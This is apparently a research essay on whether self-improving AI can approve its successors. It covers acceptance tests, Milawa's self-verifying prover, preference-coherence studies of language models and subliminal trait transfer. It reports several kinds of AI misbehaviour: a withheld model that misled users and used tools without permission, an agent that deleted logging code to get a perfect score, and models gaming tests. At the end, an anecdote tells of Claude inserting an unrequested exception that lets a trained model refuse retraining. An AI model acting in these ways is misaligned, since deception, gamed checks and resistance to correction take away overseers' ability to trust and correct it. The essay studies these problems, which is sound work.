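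The meta agents added useful features that nobody had given them, such as a lasting memory and a record of earlier versions' performance. These additions were not specific to one subject. The researchers developed hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading mathematics solutions. The transferred meta agents still produced good task agents and accounted for nearly all the benefit of the transfer.

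So the system can now change the part that proposes changes, but not the acceptance test. In the main experiments, the language models, the tasks, the evaluation procedure and the rule for picking parents all stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the parent-selection rule editable, but they describe those results as preliminary. They also say their work does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

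Other systems from 2026 divide things up in much the same way:

- MetaSkill-Evolve, which *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes, has a "meta-skill" that governs how the system analyses failures, spends its budget and proposes revisions. The system revises this meta-skill as well as its ordinary skills. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that it updates the meta-skill more slowly.
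- AIDE², in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), searches for better code for AI research agents. It judges each candidate by how well it does research on a fixed budget.
- Two systems in the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) change how they explore or what guidance their proposals follow, and neither needs to change its outer procedure. One of them, Mixture of Self-Improving Branches, does update which tasks each branch uses during development, so it reaches a little way into the testing.

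The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to addressing one of Fallenstein's concerns, that AI 1 should care about what AI 1,000,000 would be like. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole family of descendants is. But this measure is estimated from results, so it gives no general reason to trust descendants that nobody has built yet.

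*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) gives an example of a guard on the improvement method. One model, the proposer, follows a written method to propose changes to the robots' harness. A "meta-proposer" then reads what happened and rewrites the method. Before the new text takes effect, a "meta-gate" checks its length and rejects it if it contains numbers or task names, mentions the held-out tests, or tells the proposer to weaken a check.

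The rule against weakening checks seems intended for cases like the deleted markers. But the gate examines only the method's wording, and a method could encourage weaker checks implicitly, for example by recommending simpler logs. The outer loop stays fixed, but the meta-proposer reads the results that the loop uses for selection, so they can't count as an independent test. The same model also serves as robot agent, proposer and meta-proposer, so the three roles are likely to share blind spots.

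*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* identifies verification as the central challenge for self-improving systems. They have to show that a change improves later rounds without causing the objective to drift or breaking what already worked. The survey proposes held-out tests, repeated checks of old abilities, separate storage for each version, and the option of returning to an earlier version. All of these depend on something outside the agent that the agent can't alter.

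### How much of the research AI does

AI companies are, in a loose sense, the largest self-improving systems, because they use each generation of models to help build the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

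These averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, eWeek's article on OpenAI's September figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. Agents spent most of their effort on coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and watching training runs, and little on high-level planning.

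*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) fits that pattern. The researchers gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars to spend on computing. They argue that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but that much of AI research consists of deciding which ideas are promising and when to backtrack. Approving a successor partly requires this kind of judgment, because there is no answer key for whether a new model deserves trust.

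*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that public models are improving quickly at abilities relevant to AI research and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. This weakens any acceptance test that relies on measuring them.

### A successor that failed

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for the Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. An acceptance test that measured only those abilities would have passed it.

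Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to focus on making later models safer.

This is the clearest case so far of a developer rejecting a more capable successor on evidence. OpenAI compared how often the new and old models behaved badly. It could do this without predicting what the new model would do in any particular conversation or proving anything about all conversations. The critics had described roughly this procedure.

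However, the decision was about release, and a model can help build its successors without being released. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe whether a model is inside the company or in users' hands. So OpenAI has placed some checks before release. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal deployment stage.

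Some checks now happen before a model is finished. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

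Ideally, that documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in these industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Demski similarly complained that current safety arguments are informal. A safety case has to give general grounds, though nobody expects it to be a proof.

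### When the test improves and the model does not

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their evidence has limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources, each with shortcomings: fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or systems try to provoke bad behaviour. Results from fixed test cases may not carry over to real use, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during the test.

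Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a test can mislead even without any such awareness. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training directly on cases like those in one of their tests improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, also cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

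A developer who saw only the test score would have seen progress from the narrow training and might have accepted the new model. This is a more serious version of the Polyglot problem, because the best Polyglot agent kept about two-thirds of its gain on the full benchmark, while the narrowly trained Claude models showed no gain in the audits. The statistical guarantees for a long chain of changes wouldn't reveal the error either, since they cover improvement only on the score that the designers chose. A second measurement, which the training had not targeted, revealed it.

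This problem doesn't justify abandoning evidence, because developers can keep adding measurements of this kind. But someone has to choose the measurements and keep them separate from training, and a system that ran its own acceptance test would have to do both itself.

### Who does the approving

The critics were right about how real developers decide whether to accept a change. Steinhardt had asked for a concrete system in which Löb's theorem causes trouble, and none of these systems is an example. They accept thousands of lines of changed code, or entirely new models, without anyone establishing that everything the successor concludes is true. Their failures came from bad measures, broken code or a lack of earlier versions to return to.

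That supports their larger claim less than it seems to, because the parent approves its successor in the 2013 model but not in the Darwin Gödel Machine. There, the parent writes the new code but has no part in deciding whether to accept it, just as a reservoir controller has no part in approving the learning rule its engineers chose.

The fixed outer loops aren't evidence for the defenders' side either. Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the loop unchanged because evolving it might have taken exponentially more computing power. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues fixed the selection rule to isolate the effect of self-modification. Nobody reports trying to let an agent replace the acceptance test and finding that it lacked grounds for accepting a new one.

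The successors in these experiments were also not much smarter than their parents. They used the same language model with different tools and instructions, and people had written the benchmark problems and already knew the answers. In the laboratories, the gap in ability between generations is real, but people approve each new generation. This is closer to the situation Demski wants to study, in which a person has to decide whether to trust an AI, than to an AI trusting its own successor.

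The division of labour is already less clean than that. Running evaluations and monitoring training runs are among the jobs OpenAI's agents do most, and monitoring is the job they succeed at most often. If a model writes the tests for its successor, monitors the training and summarizes the results, a researcher who reads the summary and signs off still makes the decision, but she relies on the previous model's account. The quality of her decision depends on how well that model can judge a system more capable than itself, and on whether anyone has checked.

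## Where proofs and fixed axioms are used in working systems

Engineers already use proofs and fixed axioms, sometimes in programs that evaluate other programs. This counts against the critics' first premise, that self-improving AI will act on estimates and revise whatever it relies on, with no place for either. Proofs could also help a researcher who approves a new model because an older model rated it safe. If the older model's reasoning is written as a formal proof, a simple program can check it.

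### Tools that may answer "unsure"

Steinhardt drew his main counterexample from program analysis, the field that builds tools for proving facts about what programs do. Proving such facts is impossible in general, yet people do it routinely. He expected Löb's theorem to be as harmless in practice as that impossibility result.

The impossibility result he had in mind is Rice's theorem, which says that, apart from trivial cases, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Suppose a tool correctly labelled every program "safe" or "unsafe". Someone could write a reservoir controller that runs the tool on the controller's own code, floods the valley if the label is "safe", and does nothing if it is "unsafe", so the tool would be wrong either way.

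A tool that may also answer "unsure" can avoid this problem and be right whenever it gives a definite answer. An AI can then limit its proposals to changes the tool can judge. One commenter in the 2013 discussion, who knew the field, objected that undecidability comes up in it all the time. Researchers cope by designing languages and algorithms that avoid undecidability, which means they analyse fewer programs.

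Many of these tools use over-approximation: they consider everything a program might do, plus some things it can't do, because the larger set is easier to describe. Suppose rain raises a reservoir by at most 10% of its capacity per hour, and an open outlet lowers it by 15%. The controller opens the outlet for an hour whenever the level is at least 80%. A tool can divide the levels into two bands:

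- Below 80%, the outlet is closed, so an hour later the level is below 90%.
- From 80% to 100%, the outlet is open, so an hour later the level is between 65% and 95%.

Neither band leads to an overflow, so the tool reports "safe". The second band includes levels such as 97%, which never occur if the reservoir starts below 80%, but including them does not make the result wrong.

A cruder tool might put every level into one band and record separately that the outlet may be open or closed. It must then include a level of 99% with the outlet closed, even though the controller never allows that combination. The level could then rise to 109%, so the tool returns "unsure". Over-approximation can cause false alarms like this one, but it can't make a dangerous controller look safe if the figures for rain and drainage are right. If the tool returns "unsure" for an AI's design, the AI can try one that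 is easier to analyse.

Fallenstein thought the comparison missed MIRI's point. Her concern was the kind of reasoning involved, and she didn't object to rejecting some safe programs because nobody could prove them safe. Existing tools follow a program's steps. For example, they can show that a program will stop because a counter goes down by one on each pass through a loop that ends at zero. This method doesn't help with her chain of a million AIs, where each one designs the next.

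The reservoir tool has this difficulty if the controller may replace itself with a program that nobody has written yet. The tool has no information about how the new program will set the outlet, so it has to allow for every setting and returns "unsure". The designers could let the controller install only programs that the tool has marked "safe", but the tool would then have to establish that programs it marks "safe" are safe, which is a claim about the tool itself. If the tool works by finding proofs in a theory T, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that claim in T.

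Steinhardt was right that tools can do plenty of useful work despite a theoretical limit, but his example doesn't show that such tools can approve a better version of themselves.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs, verifies more powerful versions of its own proof checker. Jared Davis described it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), his doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin. Milawa starts with a simple proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning and is short enough for people to verify by reading it. The project's web page, *Milawa*, describes how this checker, labeled A, verifies a more powerful checker B, B verifies C, and so on.

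More powerful checkers are useful because Level 1 proofs are enormously long. Deriving "Q or P" from "P or Q" takes three lines at Level 1. Level 2 accepts it as a single step and adds 25 other rules. Level 11, the last, accepts whole sequences of proof strategies as one step.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how the program changes proof checkers. Its core, the kernel, has a "switch" command that installs a new checker only after the user has proved what they call the fidelity claim, and the current checker must accept that proof. The claim is roughly that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that Level 1 would accept.

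For the "P or Q" rule, Davis wrote a function that takes any Level 1 proof of "P or Q" and adds the steps needed to reach "Q or P". He then proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof, so nobody has to run the function.

Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult proof, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions.

| Checker | Size of the proof (million memory cells) | Time to check it |
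|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | not completed, even with over 25 GB of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

Milawa resembles the 2013 model in a way that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives do not. In those systems, a fixed outer program decides which new versions to keep. In Milawa, the old checker has to accept the case for the new one, and it does so on general grounds, before anyone has written the proofs that the new checker will go on to accept. (Milawa doesn't invent its successors, though. Davis designed all the levels himself.)

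Davis used the Level 11 prover to find the proofs that Level 11 can be trusted, which risks circularity. *Metamath Zero* (2019), a paper about another prover built to verify itself, notes that a prover's proof of its own correctness is circular. Davis compares such a proof to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" He translated the proof about each level into a form that the level below could check, so trusting the proofs did not depend on Level 11.

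### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

The fidelity claim is "if the new checker accepts φ, then Level 1 proves φ". Both halves are about proofs of φ, not about whether φ is true. Löb's theorem is about a different statement, "if Level 1 proves φ, then φ".

For example, when φ is "0 = 1", the fidelity claim is that if the new checker accepts a proof of 0 = 1, Level 1 has one too. This would hold even if Level 1 were inconsistent, so it doesn't imply that Level 1 is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, if Level 1 is consistent, it can't prove that it is.

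When the current checker accepts a proof of φ, Milawa's kernel adds φ to its list of theorems, so later proofs can use it. Davis programmed this rule into the kernel because he believed the logic was sound. Milawa never has to prove that every formula its checkers accept is true. If each new checker is faithful, the rule adds only formulas that Level 1 could have proved with enough time and memory.

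The argument for trusting Level 3 shows where the belief in soundness comes in.

1. Level 2 accepts a proof that Level 3 is faithful.
2. Level 2 is itself faithful, so there is a Level 1 proof that Level 3 is faithful, although nobody may ever write it out.
3. What Level 1 proves is true, so Level 3 is faithful.

Löb's theorem keeps the 2013 agent from taking the step in the last line. In Milawa's case, people take that step from outside the system, and they rely on the same belief about Level 1 for every later level, so the chain doesn't need a weaker theory at each handover.

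Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, distinguishes principles that extend what a logic can prove from those that only make its proofs more efficient. Milawa uses the second kind. Its Level 11 is far more capable than Level 1 in practice, but it can't prove anything from the same axioms that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. An agent built this way could get much better at reasoning but could never adopt a new basic assumption, however well that assumption had worked elsewhere.

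Harrison doubted that provers needed to replace their checkers. He preferred the approach of the LCF system, in which users may write any program to find proofs, but every proof must pass through a small, fixed set of basic rules. These rules play the same role as the permanent checker in the 2013 model, where a parent checks each of its successor's proofs and never hands over that job. Harrison argued that the LCF approach was usually fast enough, because users spent most of their time thinking of the proof. He also warned against adding rules simply because they look right, since "obviously sound" extensions often turn out to be unsound.

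### From provable to true

The fidelity claim does not protect against a mistake in Level 1. If Level 1 contained a contradiction, every formula would be provable in it, and even a checker that accepted every formula would count as faithful. Davis relied on people to examine the original logic. To prevent new contradictions, he had the kernel require users to prove that each function they define always finishes, because each definition adds an axiom. Without this rule, a user could define f(x) as f(x) + 1, which contradicts the theorem that no object equals itself plus one.

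In 2015, Davis and Myreen replaced much of this human checking with proofs in another theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code follow the logic, and that a program written specially to run the kernel runs it correctly. Together, these proofs show that Milawa, run this way, never proves anything false in its own logic.

The work uncovered two minor bugs, one of which let the kernel accept certain badly formed definitions as axioms. Davis and Myreen didn't see how anyone could use either bug to prove a falsehood. Both bugs were in the text of Davis's dissertation, but many careful readers had missed them, even though the program was designed to be obviously correct. The fidelity proofs had not revealed them either.

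HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4 uses a stronger logic. According to Davis and Myreen, Harrison also used stronger logics to prove weaker ones consistent in HOL Light, a related prover. He used HOL with an extra axiom to prove ordinary HOL consistent, and used ordinary HOL to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar likewise needed an extra assumption about very large sets to get from "φ is provable" to φ in HOL4. That assumption couldn't be used again inside the inner copy of the logic to justify a further step, so repeated steps required an infinite series of such assumptions.

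People who verify provers do run into the limits set by Gödel and Löb. This partly answers Steinhardt's request for a concrete example, though the problem is mild. Verifiers get around it by adding an axiom or using a stronger prover, which they can do because they are outside the system. An agent restricted to its original axioms can't do either.

Even the HOL4 proof leaves room for doubt. Davis and Myreen note that HOL4, the operating system or the hardware could have bugs, and that their formal definition of truth might not match what they meant.

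### Whether trust has to be proof

A contributor to LessWrong has argued that the Löbian obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust, under which one agent trusts another only if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. By that definition, no agent of this kind trusts even itself, yet every agent acts on its own conclusions. The contributor thought an agent has to assume that its logic fits the world. A chess program whose rules leave out castling may reason perfectly and still be wrong about the game, and further logic won't reveal the mistake. An agent that makes this assumption about its own proofs should also make it about anyone else's proofs in the same logic.

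Demski replied that the agent has to use the assumption somehow. If the agent adds it as an axiom, it gets a stronger theory that can justify trusting the old theory but not itself. If the assumption doesn't affect its decisions, the agent still can't approve its successor. Demski kept asking for a design, and the contributor answered that the obstacle concerns only a subordinate's reasoning, while ensuring that the subordinate acts acceptably on that reasoning is a separate problem. Demski thought solving the obstacle meant being able to decide to hand over important tasks. He later wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

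Milawa is the kind of design the contributor asked for, at least for checking proofs. Its assumption of soundness lies in the instruction to record whatever the current checker accepts. He was therefore right that a system can rely on a successor's proofs without a theorem that they are true.

Applying the same idea to actions would mean changing the 2013 agent's rule. The reservoir controller could install a successor after proving that the successor moves a valve only when some proof in T supports the move, without also proving that the reservoir never overflows. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, and the controller could approve any number of faster successors this way.

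However, this rule protects only against unjustified actions. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepted no proofs would also pass the fidelity test, and would be "perfectly safe, though not useful". A controller that never moved a valve would also pass, even during a flood. The designers could require each successor to do whatever the old version would have done, much as Milawa's higher levels continue to accept lower-level steps. But in the procrastination paradox the old version only leaves the button to the next one, so a line of faithful successors could still postpone pressing it forever. The contributor's argument removes the obstacle to relying on proofs, but Demski was right that handing over a task requires more than that.

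Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests letting the second agent only search for proofs, while the first agent acts on the results. He considers the problem much harder if the second agent may also act, because the first must then vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make.

### Proofs have become cheaper

The labor and computation needed for formal proofs used to be among the strongest arguments against using them in AI. Milawa and the program that runs it took about four person-years to develop and verify. The proofs for all the levels contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes, and checking them on the verified system takes five days.

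By late 2026, AI could find formal proofs that had been out of reach. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described how OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The result came with a proof checked in the theorem prover Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

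A proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Davis and Myreen note that a proof-finding program can be huge and unreliable as long as a simple program checks its output. A language model could therefore write a proof about its successor, and people would need to trust only the checker and the statement proved. A learned system can combine human-like reasoning with formal proof by using its own unreliable judgement to search for proofs that a fixed program then checks. In 2013, Steinhardt and Fallenstein discussed the two largely as alternatives.

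The same method can produce verified software, with an AI writing both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Some parts of a self-improving system are well suited to such proofs. For example, the statistical designs of Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator where candidate changes can't rewrite it. That no candidate program can alter the evaluator's files is an exact statement about code, which someone could try to prove. A similar guarantee for the code that recorded tool use would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from getting a perfect score by deleting that code.

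### The difficulty of saying what to prove

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was already an exact statement when the AI started working on it, but getting better at finding proofs doesn't turn "this model will act well" into an exact statement.

Even simple specifications can be wrong. Davis gives the example of proving that a sorting program returns an ordered rearrangement of its input. If the specification required only an ordered list, a program could meet it by always returning an empty list. A reservoir controller could satisfy "the reservoir never overflows" by keeping the reservoir empty and leaving the town without water. Both proofs would be correct, and making proofs easier to produce would not fix the specifications.

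Over-approximation loses precision as it passes through a neural network. For example, suppose a small network has one input x between 0 and 2. One unit outputs x, a second outputs the larger of x − 1 and 0, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The result always lies between 0 and 1. A tool that tracks each unit separately computes a range of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so it can only bound the result between −1 and 2. If a negative result were dangerous, the tool would return "unsure".

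Splitting the input range in half solves the problem here. The tool finds results between 0 and 1 for x from 0 to 1, and between 0 and 2 for x from 1 to 2, so it can rule out a negative result. But halving the range of each of 300 inputs gives far too many combinations to check. Better tools split only where it helps, and some useful statements about small networks can be proved. Large language models have billions of weights and accept very long inputs, which makes proving even an exactly stated property much harder.

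The lack of a suitable property to prove is a more fundamental problem than the arithmetic. One could train a second network to rate honesty and try to prove that the new model's answers always get a high rating. The proof would be only as good as the rating network, which is also learned and may rate answers highly when they merely sound honest.

Milawa avoids this problem because Level 1 defines what counts as a proof, and Davis could compare every later checker with that definition. Good behaviour has no comparable definition. A developer could try to prove that a new model always gives the same answers as a trusted old one, which would be useful if the new model were only meant to run faster. But a model meant to make better decisions has to give some different answers, and the proof would need a criterion for which differences are improvements.

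## Whether a learned system has a goal to pass on

In the 2013 model, a parent agent can judge each of its successor's actions by whether it serves the goal sentence G, even if the successor acts very differently from the parent. Both agents store G as a string of symbols, so "the goal is preserved" means exactly that the two strings match, which a simple program could check.

Giving a successor the same goal symbols as its parent does not guarantee that it has the same goal. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI 2)*, a commenter imagined an AI that could revise its beliefs but never its goal, and pointed out that the goal would make sense only in the context of certain beliefs. Suppose engineers add an overflow basin beside the reservoir. If the successor's axioms count the basin as part of "the reservoir" and the parent's don't, the two controllers have the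 same G but guard against different events. The 2013 agents avoid this problem by sharing their axioms as well. Nobody writes G or axioms into a language model, so someone has to find out whether training has produced anything that serves the same purpose.

### From a sentence to a utility function

A goal that is only true or false works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that in a coming storm the reservoir has a 10% chance of overflowing with both outlets open and a 50% chance with one open. An overflow is possible either way, so T doesn't prove "if b, then G" for either action, and the controller has no reason to prefer opening both. The designers could change G to "the chance of an overflow stays below 20%". That would separate these two options, but the controller would then treat a 19% chance and a 1% chance as equally good.

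A utility function solves this by giving every outcome a number. If a dry valley counts as 1 and a flooded one as 0, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the controller opens both outlets. Two agents have the same goal if one's utility function is the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, because both functions then rank all gambles in the same order. For example, U and 2U + 3 represent the same goal.

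Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made little progress on extending their work to expected utility. Their abstract calls the extension "very crude" and leaves open what rule a self-modifying agent should use to make decisions with probabilities. When he announced the draft, Yudkowsky criticized three rules for agents with limited computing power. Maximizing expected utility is impossible, since the agent would have to compare every program it could write. Satisficing, which means accepting anything above a set standard, is too weak. A controller that accepts any successor with at least a 90% chance of success might install one that offers 91% when another offers 99.9%. He considered the third rule, used in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, underspecified.

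He also pointed out that pairing an unreliable suggester with a strict checker works for proofs but not for probabilities. The suggester could present nine favourable rain forecasts and omit the tenth. The checker would find no mistake in the argument and so might approve a disastrous action.

Soares's 2014 agents and the agents in Demski's theorem do use expected utility, but in both cases the theorist hands them the utility function.

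### Minds made of many parts

Sinick doubted that a real general intelligence, with its many interacting parts, would have a goal to pass on. His comparison with the Chinese economy fits this doubt, because an economy can improve itself without storing a goal anywhere. He wrote that he reacted to the 2013 draft much as he would to a paper on keeping China's GDP from falling. He thought such a paper might conceivably help with AI, but he would bet heavily against it. Governments steady an economy with measures such as banking rules and courts, and the measures that keep values steady in an AI with many parts might be just as remote from theorems about a goal sentence.

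Yudkowsky's reply about prices has merit. People want steel for the sake of other things, such as bridges, and want a few final goods for their own sake. The market price of steel derives from the value people place on those final goods, although no central office calculates it. A theorem that one economy could build another with the same prices for final goods would therefore show that a system can preserve a goal without containing a sentence that states it.

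But the reply assumes that the system has a fixed layer of final values from which the rest follows. Suppose a flood office, a water company and a power station run the reservoir together, and each month's release depends on which of them argues best. If a reform gives the power station better analysts, the water level will rise, although none of the three has changed its goal. Checking each one's goal would therefore miss the change in how the reservoir is run.

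### Testing models for consistent preferences

Whether language models are more like this reservoir or an agent with a utility function is partly an empirical question. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No such function fits a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles by asking 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively, produced fewer cycles, and made choices that a fitted utility function described more accurately. The paper concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow. If so, training might eventually produce the well-defined goal that Sinick thought a general AI would lack.

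Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took statements from the earlier study and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about free speech, for instance, might range from people being allowed to criticize the government only at home to people being allowed to do so anywhere under the protection of the courts. After an audit by another language model, 100 ladders remained.

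Each model then compared every rung with 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. If a model's preferences are consistent, it should choose a better rung at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement. On average, the 16 model set-ups met this condition in 59.5% of cases. Yet when the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A model's preferences might therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to an outside statement, and that statement to rung 5.

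The table shows how often four models kept the full order and how often their choices showed a statistically reliable trend up the ladder, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Full order kept, off → on | Reliable trend, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
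| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |

Larger models weren't always more consistent, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more consistent than the largest, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. Their evidence is good within the GPT-5.4 family but mixed elsewhere, because GLM-4.5 kept the order less often with reasoning (70.7%) than without (79.5%).

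A model that gave the same answer for all seven rungs would also pass the test of order, because its rate of choosing the ladder would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score, but its curves are notably flat and it shows a trend least often. The right-hand column therefore suggests that some of its apparent consistency may come from ignoring differences between the rungs.

The test is strict in another respect, because a curve has six steps and one small dip is enough to fail it. If dips occurred independently, an 8% chance of a dip at each step would lower the pass rate to about 60%. For about 95% of the ladders, a rung's position also helped predict choices held out of the analysis. So these models' preferences have a direction, but they are not orderly enough for a single utility function to capture.

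The failures were most common on topics where people disagree. With reasoning on, models kept the order in 89% of cases about life and species, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in the text they learned from. If that is right, a parent model has the least definite values to pass on for the topics where people would most want to know what its successor values.

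Yudkowsky and Soares now describe language models in terms Sinick might have used. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another online supplement to their book, they write that in mid-2025 it didn't quite make sense to speak of "the preferences" of modern AIs. They think a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" is a more likely description. They add that these systems are only beginning to behave as if they wanted things, which leaves room for later systems to have more definite goals.

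### Character that depends on context

Developers try to give their models stable values, but the results so far fit the view that a model's values are a tangle. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI has a similar worry and cites research in which models that learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour became misaligned more broadly. Bad behaviour learned in one context may therefore spread more widely than good behaviour does.

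If a parent and its successor are equally honest with customers in every test, that is weak evidence about whether the successor will be as honest when it reports on its own experiments. Giving both the same training doesn't settle the question either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then end up with different values after identical alignment training, because they had been trained on different documents beforehand.

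This result is also encouraging because it means developers have some influence over how training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic likewise had more success teaching the reasons for good behaviour than demonstrating it. But developers still have to find out which values a model has learned, and Lindsey reports that this is getting harder in one respect. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers can learn less from reading what it writes. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

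### What one model passes to another

The 2013 agent deliberately passes on its goal by copying G. Language models can pass on a trait without anybody intending it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated queries. They then train a "student" model on those answers and ask it about the trait.

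The unrelated task can be as simple as continuing a sequence of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on such numbers will sometimes say that its favourite animal is the cat, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The teacher doesn't have to write the data. In a variant called Logit-Linear Selection, it scores existing examples, and researchers keep the ones it scores highest. An AI that chose training data for its successor would be in a similar position.

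This form of inheritance is much less dependable than copying a sentence. It works most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, so a developer who trains a new model from scratch has less reason to expect it. The LoRA paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If that is correct, the effect may matter much less for developers who retrain all the weights. A liking for cats is also much simpler than a system of values, and the student may not acquire exactly the trait the teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show the teacher's trait or a related one.

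A case from December 2026 is closer to an AI shaping its successor, though it is only an anecdote. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he hadn't requested, which allowed a model to decline to carry out "with its own hands" a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many of the documents it was trained on, although the same method taught it other unlikely beliefs about itself.

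Claude may have favoured the exception, or it may have repeated a common formula, the explanation it gave when Lundqvist pressed it. The change would matter either way, because it affected whether people could correct the trained model later. Lundqvist found it by looking into why the experiment had failed.

### Stating what a successor should keep

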